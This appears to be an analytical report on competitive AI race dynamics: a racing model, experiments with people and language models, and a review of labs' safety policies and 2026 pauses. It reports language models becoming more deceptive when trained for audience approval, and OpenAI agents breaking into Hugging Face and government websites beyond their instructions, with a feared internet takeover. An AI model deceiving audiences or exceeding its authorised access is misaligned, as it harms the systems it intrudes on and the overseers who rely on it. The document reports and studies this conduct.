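A lab that decides alone also has to consider its odds of winning the prize the labs compete for, which makes up half of the total value at stake. Arriving earlier improves those odds. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. At the margin, this adds 2.5 percentage points to the loss from a month's delay, bringing it to 2.75%.

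The lab also bears only part of the danger it creates. Its speed puts all three labs at risk, but it counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total. It therefore demands three times as much hazard reduction before it will wait, and its hurdle is 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3% a month. In general,

racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the contest to a head start and π the prize's share of the total value. With Gan's numbers this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5. It is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

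| Three labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab counts only its own loss | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
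| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | n/a | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

On these numbers, competition accounts for 69 of the 75 percentage points of risk. But a research share of 0.06% for almost six years is close to a complete pause, and the labs get through the takeoff period only because computing power doubles every six months. The bottom row is more useful for anyone who doubts that a rule could last that long. It shows that a rule that delayed the end of the takeoff period by a year would remove 28 points of risk.

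How much of the gap is due to the contest, and how much to the danger that each lab ignores, depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule. If the labs first start counting all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply. Ignoring two thirds of the danger triples every private reason to hurry, including the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when it is removed first, 20% when it is removed second and 44% on average.

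### More labs, and one careful lab

Going from two labs to four raises the racing hurdle from 5% to 10.6% a month and the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. With four, the labs put everything they can into research. These figures are based on the assumption that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, individual labs may slow down as others enter, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

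*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects achieving human-level general AI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

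The same critical number determines whether giving firms more resources helps. Firms with more resources always move faster, but in an industry with few firms they can also become safer, because they have enough for both.

One careful lab in a race achieves much less than a common rule. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which achieves 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. Most of that comes from the careful lab's own restraint, since the chance would fall to about 61% even if the others didn't slow down at all. The careful lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1% under the model's contest formula. With milder restraint, one lab achieves only a slightly larger share of the common rule's improvement. If one lab cuts its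 research to 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 68%, and if all three do, it is 52%, so the single lab achieves about 30% of the improvement.

Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, they find that rivals should slow down in response to a firm's credible commitment, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. His baseline is exactly at that boundary, so a small amount of restraint by one lab has no effect on the others.

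A lab with cautious management may be no safer than its rivals. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models players who choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it to compete. In every equilibrium where the players don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, even if some care much more about the danger than others.

### Where the inputs come from

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It also guessed that a system of outside risk assessments would lower the risk to about 40%, and Gan used that guess to set how quickly safety research lowers the risk.

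Gan also assumed that racing labs would choose a 50% research share, then worked out how sensitive the contest must be to make them do so. The model is therefore not evidence that real labs race that hard. It shows that if they do, and if the risk is near 75%, impatience and ignoring danger are not enough to explain it, and there must also be a large reward for arriving early.

For some inputs no contest sensitivity produces a 50% research share. This happens when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Neither is far-fetched. Gan cites published median forecasts for the takeoff period of 9 to 18 months, and surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. (The surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average case.)

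The labs still race in these cases. If the takeoff period is shorter and the contest is as sensitive as before, they race even harder, because speed reduces their exposure to danger by more. If the risk is lower, impatience and the danger they ignore are enough to push them past 50%, so the contest isn't needed to explain the result.

The model also leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the takeoff period and the losses a catastrophe would cause to everyone else. Its common rule is the best one for the labs, and a rule that also protected the public might be stricter. Gan counts no danger after the takeoff period ends, so the race is one-off by assumption, and we can't tell from his figures whether the loss would occur again in a later race.

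### Common errors

In both models, safety competes with either a team's score or other uses of computing power. In practice, safety work doesn't always slow a developer down or make its product worse, but some of it does. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples and found that the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that measures that block dangerous uses of a model often have drawbacks too, because they can also restrict beneficial uses.

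Other methods reduce a model's usefulness very little. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data, which improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general abilities. Since results vary with the method and the test, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety reduces usefulness.

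Competition threatens only the safety work that costs more than it brings in, so counting all safety work as threatened overstates the loss.

The overlap can also lead to the opposite error. If developers report work that also advances capabilities as safety spending, competition will seem to have removed less safety than it has. A researcher can improve a model's safety score by making the model more capable in general, so *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that safety work should be judged by how much it adds to the improvement that would have happened anyway. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities. When it modelled a rule that reserved 25% of computing power for safety, it assumed this work would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% spent on them directly.

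People also tend to overlook that labs can speed up when safety improves. Suppose safety research became 25% more productive in Gan's model. At the old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%, but racing labs would raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk would fall only to 66%. Labs also speed up if a regulator makes each of them spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. They divert computing power from serving customers to meet the requirement and to raise capability research to 75%. The risk is then 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. This is why Gan expects no slowdown from the safety audits that six companies accepted at the White House in September 2026.

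Subsidies can have similar side effects. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the extra computing power improves safety or performance faster. Subsidising a developer often helps if it is much more careful than its rivals, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat more careful.

Perhaps the most common error is to assume that a high risk means competition has removed a lot of safety. In Gan's model, if safety researchers learned nothing from extra months, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, so labs under a common rule would go as fast as labs in a race. Competition would then account for none of the risk, however high it was. The estimate depends at least as much on how quickly safety research progresses as on how fiercely the labs compete.

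## What experiments show about behaviour in a race

In models of the AI race, competitors work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Researchers have tested how players behave in artificial races, using paid volunteers, language models and people who work on AI policy. None of these players was running an AI company, so each result needs some interpretation before it can count as evidence about the real race.

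### Volunteers in pairs

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Players got 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

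A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything, but the loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. The players were therefore in a trap only at the two higher levels. Even when the maximum was 90%, a single Unsafe move was tempting, because in a nine-round race against somebody who always chose Safe, it would win the whole prize at a 10% risk.

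The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that their appetite for risk (measured by a choice between gambles) would predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% condition later, and its difference from the other two was modest but statistically significant.

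The clearest other pattern was that players responded to their opponent's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of switching to Unsafe by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.61 in the fullest regression, p = 0.002). For example, a player who would switch half the time after the opponent chose Safe would switch about 65% of the time after the opponent chose Unsafe.

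The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.30, p = 0.048). When the researchers left each player's first move out of the regression, the coefficient was −0.24 and no longer significant (p = 0.11). The effect also reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe: they were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

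These findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. Registering a prediction in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever pattern happened to work. Testing twenty unrelated patterns in pure noise gives a 64% chance of finding at least one with p below 0.05, so a p-value of 0.048 in one version of an exploratory regression could easily be luck. The evidence for a response to the opponent's move is stronger, because the effect was significant in every version of the main regression that included it. But the estimate shrank to 0.28 (p = 0.057) in a separate analysis that allowed for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout.

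Everyone in the experiment played against a rival, so we can't tell from it how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Playing Unsafe also put only the player who chose it at risk. A player who stayed Safe lost nothing if the other had a setback, and at 90% could even do better by staying half a step behind an Unsafe opponent and letting him run the risk. A careful AI company is not protected in this way from a catastrophe that its rival causes, so it has less reason to hold back. On the other hand, some people who gamble with their own £2 might be more careful if a setback also ruined the other player. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

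### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent replication. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 54% for its GPT-5.4-nano. It was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite ranged from 73% to 83%.

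GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but played differently from people. Its opponent's last move did little to predict its choices, carrying 7% of the weight in a statistical model of its play, compared with 48% for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the stated risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%. Pham and colleagues also sorted everyone's opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two, both of which began with both sides playing Safe.

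They also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. As the number of players rose, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model became steadily less safe with more competitors, although theoretical work mostly predicts that players will. This is weak evidence against those predictions, because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading or tied for the lead (20%). Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, which chose Unsafe 87% of the time when last and 84% when leading or tied.

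We learn little about company managers from this. Changing the prompt's description of the executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues reported a detailed comprehension test for a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. Unsafe play still ranged from 17% to 83% under the same payoffs, so knowing the payoffs of a race is not enough to predict how its players will behave.

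### Models trained to win an audience

In these games, somebody has to choose the unsafe option. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition can reduce honesty without anyone choosing dishonesty. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. They always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

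For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions of a message, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misleading sales claims and for figures that did not appear in the source.

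The table gives results for the second method. (The paper's abstract pairs some gains in success with increases in deception from a different model or training method.)

| Task and type of deception | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misleading claims | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misleading claims | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
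| Elections, invented figures | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, invented figures | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, invented figures | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, invented figures | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows and fell in the last. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, a relative increase of 189%, or about three more deceptive posts in every hundred. The table leaves out populist language in campaign speeches and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media, which also rose for both models.

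El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people they described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales claims and populist language rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Invented figures in campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou also asked real people to choose between sales pitches, and the trained Llama model's pitch won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so the gain in persuasiveness was real. But its misleading claims rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained version. Qwen's misleading claims rose more, although training barely improved its sales. El and Zou did not report a comparison with models trained on messages picked without regard to popularity, so some of the increase in deception may come from the training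 itself and not from selecting popular messages.

The result fits Alexander's account of a trap, but it doesn't show a race to the bottom, because each model went through only one round of training and competed against an earlier version of itself, not a rival that was also adapting. The result also concerns honesty towards an audience, and competition may affect that differently from how it affects the testing a company does before release.

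### Games with expert players

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which four teams, usually the United States, China and two technology companies, compete to develop AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In at least 39 of them, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

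A race between the companies "almost always" developed when all research was public. Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then often neglected it themselves until the end. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, one of them often cheated. No team delayed deploying the final technology because of safety concerns, although the person running the game explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

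The races themselves are weak evidence, because the designers built much of the racing into the rules. Each team had its own victory conditions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. They relied on the recollections of three people who had also helped design the game, run the sessions and decide the results of many moves. Those three had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper doesn't say how many games turned into races. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an earlier version, lists education and raising awareness among its aims, and a game meant to teach people about the dangers of racing should be expected to produce races.

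The players' refusal to delay is harder to dismiss, because the rules allowed a delay and many players knew why it might matter. But a dice roll decided whether the technology was safe, and players who lost the roll lost only an afternoon's game. A manager who could lose their family and company might choose to delay.

### Whether a new rival would restart unsafe play

The human experiment, the training experiment and the role-playing games suggest that good intentions are not enough to prevent unsafe behaviour. Volunteers who disliked risk played Unsafe about as often as those who liked it, models deceived their audiences despite instructions to stick to the facts, and players who worked on AI safety deployed anyway. We would expect this in a trap, but none of these studies measures how strong the trap is for real companies.

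The experiments also didn't test what happens when a new competitor joins partway through. The closest evidence is how the volunteers responded to each other's moves. If two careful companies behaved like the volunteers, a newcomer that was visibly cutting corners would make each of them more likely to do the same. If each would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, it would now do so about 65% of the time according to the main regression, or about 57% according to the more cautious analysis. The volunteers were also more likely to choose Safe after seeing their opponent do so, which gives some reason for hope.

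It is much less clear that a newcomer would restart unsafe play merely by catching up. In the experiment, a player could gain ground only by choosing Unsafe while the opponent chose Safe, so anyone who saw a rival catching up had also seen that rival take risks. A real company can catch up by copying published methods or buying more computing power, without being less careful than the leader. In the role-playing games, teams also caught up by stealing research, and thefts on the last turn often destabilised the game.

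So a careless newcomer will probably restart some unsafe play, but there is little experimental evidence that a careful one would. Companies may find it hard to tell the two apart, because they often have to guess what a rival is doing and may assume the worst, whereas the volunteers saw every move as soon as both players had made it. An experiment could test this by adding a third player after two others had settled into playing Safe, and varying how the newcomer behaves and how much of that behaviour the others can see.

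## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

Unlike the volunteers in the race experiment, AI companies have their own safety rules and publish some of them in advance, so outsiders can see when a company changes a rule and what reason it gives.

If competition is driving a company into a race to the bottom, three things should be true: the company lowers a safety standard, it does so because of what its rivals are doing or are likely to do, and it would have kept the standard if they had matched it.

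Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy to see whether a standard has fallen, but it is harder to establish why it fell. A company that wanted to drop a burdensome rule anyway can blame its rivals, and a company that is reacting to a rival may prefer to give a technical reason. Nobody can observe what the company would have done if its rivals had been more careful. The nearest substitute is a conditional promise, in which the company states in advance what it will do if its rivals are careful. If they do become careful, the company's behaviour will show whether it meant the promise.

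Several kinds of company behavior would count against a race to the bottom. A company might keep an expensive standard for years even though its rivals had nothing like it. It might drop a standard when it was far ahead and had no competitive reason to do so. Or it might not return to a standard it had dropped, even after its rivals adopted it.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

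Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training or delay deployment if its models became too capable for its safety measures. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the October 2024 version still contained a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

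Even the early versions let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in response to what others did. In 2023 it reserved this right for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. In that case, it said, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

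Anthropic dropped the general promise in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it explained that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

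Anthropic lowered a written standard and named its rivals as the reason. It was acting on what it expected them to do, since no careful developer had yet paused and been overtaken by careless ones. In a stag hunt, such an expectation is enough to cause a race, because a lab that lacks confidence in its rival goes fast even if the rival has done nothing wrong. Relying on a forecast also makes Anthropic's explanation harder to check, because outsiders can examine a rival's conduct but not Anthropic's forecast of it.

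Anthropic has changed other standards without mentioning rivals. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 protections to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against such insiders. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for models that help people make new chemical or biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. A model now has to be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need to recruit. But the weapons now need only threaten harm comparable to COVID-19's, whereas version 3.0 required far greater harm.

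The 2025 change loosened a rule, and the 2026 change loosened one part of a rule and tightened another. These revisions are poor evidence of the company's motive, because a company in a hurry to release its models might want them, but so might one that was honestly correcting its rules.

### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. In the first two, "highly capable" has a special meaning, explained below.

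| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it can |
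| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The commitment in the top row lasts only as long as the lead. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly, because it gives up its lead to improve safety and can't do so once the lead is gone.

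The middle row comes closest to a promise to keep the standard if rivals match it. But it applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of meeting the condition, the chance that all of them meet it is 51% with three competitors and 26% with six.

The appendix has no row for a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation a trap produces. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. That leaves the company free to decide at the time, when the pressure to continue would be greatest.

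The first two commitments also begin late, because they apply only once a model is highly capable. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for at most five times what they cost. The threshold is also met if automated research has plausibly made AI progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, and progress is also twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI research tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stayed constant or fell. It reasoned that other factors slowing progress might keep cancelling out the acceleration.

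A conditional promise, to be careful only if rivals are, has one advantage over the promise of 2023 in that it gives those rivals a reason to be careful too. Rivals can take advantage of a company that will be careful whatever happens. The volunteers in the race experiment responded to each other's safe moves somewhat like this, but they saw every move. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation applies.

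### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses complaints from Nathan Calvin, one of the company's critics. Calvin objects that in version 3 of its main policy, Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He adds that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework alongside its main policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. He also cites the company's remark, after the White House safety accord of September 2026, that "you can't do safety from second place".

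Critics have a good case that Anthropic broke a promise. A company makes a commitment like this to bind itself later, when keeping it has become difficult. Anthropic could foresee in 2023 that it might have less careful competitors, and it wrote an exception for the most extreme ones. People who joined or supported the company because of the promise got less than they had reason to expect.

In its favour, Anthropic announced and explained the change instead of keeping the old wording and finding a way around it. The more important defence is that keeping the promise might have made the world less safe. A LessWrong commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave illustrative numbers for this argument. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when anyone else in the race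 does, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

The argument for racing depends on how Anthropic's presence affects other developers. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic finishes first and 60% if another developer does. If Anthropic would finish first half the time, racing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, compared with 60% if it stops. But if its presence makes every developer hurry, and this lowers the chance by ten points whoever finishes first, racing also gives only 60%. Amodei accepts this tension in his November essay. He writes that a leading company can do more to pull others towards good practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks the company's record supports its strategy overall.

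Any developer that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument. If several do, they will race each other, each believing it is reducing the risk.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat their rivals

By April 2025, OpenAI had stated in its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they were.

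In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole field applies them. It also warned that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Of the three companies, OpenAI set the most demanding conditions for lowering a standard. It requires that a rival has already released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic acted on an expectation in 2026 and Google DeepMind left the condition open. If every developer followed OpenAI's rule, none of them could start a race to the bottom, because each could lower its safeguards only after somebody else had gone lower. A newcomer without such a rule could still start one, and the others could then lower their safeguards until they were only slightly more careful than the newcomer.

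These clauses show that all three companies expected competition to put pressure on their standards, but they are not evidence that OpenAI or Google DeepMind has lowered a standard for that reason.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to ask publicly for limits on every company. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. It disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

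The statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed in late July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives also signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the means to slow down later and did not commit their employers to slowing down immediately. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, so it was not simply a staff revolt.

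In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to do well in a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

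He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies, but slowing down depended on the other two steps. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) called the commitment serious but pointed out that outside scrutiny was the only step Anthropic would take alone.

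Altman matched the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis also expressed support. President Trump refused a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

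David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, replied that the companies were already free to slow down. Each company is free to do so separately, but this does not refute the idea of a trap, because players in a prisoner's dilemma are also free to cooperate and still lose by doing so alone. The companies are less free to slow down together. Infobae notes that Amodei's second step would need the US government to grant an antitrust exemption before competitors could discuss a common pace. Still, Sacks's reply makes it worth checking whether any of the companies did slow down on its own.

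### What the companies did next

Two of them did, at least in part. OpenAI had begun slowing its training before Amodei's essay appeared. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training. Heath reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026).

In late September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A week later, on 28 September, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed*. The model had become more persistent in completing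 tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that this version "didn't quite meet the bar".

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. More than 100 technical employees moved from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

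Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained AI for research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If a company trained a new model every two months, such a wait would take up about a quarter of each model's time as the newest.

Customers would have noticed little of this during the autumn, because new products kept appearing. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in the preceding months, including updates to its most advanced lines, Mythos and Fable. A company can release models it has already trained while it delays the next one. More worryingly, it can also hold back a release, as Musk suggested, and use the unreleased model to speed up its own research.

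In late November, Axios published an investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

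Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that executives would put profit before safety. This is limited evidence, because the fear concerns future decisions and, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes, Axios did not name the employees. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down "even when it costs us".

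Anthropic was under real commercial pressure by then. It had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and its value reached $2 trillion that day. On the morning of the Axios report, its shares fell below their initial price before the market opened. Amodei's essay announcing the delay came 11 days after the shares began trading. A company that cared only about its share price would have had reason to avoid delaying its next product, although an unscrupulous company might have expected investors to reward a show of caution.

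### How much the restraint cost

A company's restraint is evidence against a race to the bottom only if the company gives up something that a rival could gain. AI companies' main acts of restraint in 2026 differ a good deal in this respect.

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit security flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. About two months later, in June, it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. Amodei has since listed the delay among the choices that cost the company money. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A company with that much of a lead could wait two months without falling behind, at least in this area. The delay is therefore good evidence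 that a leader will use some of its lead for safety, but little evidence of what Anthropic would do in a close race.

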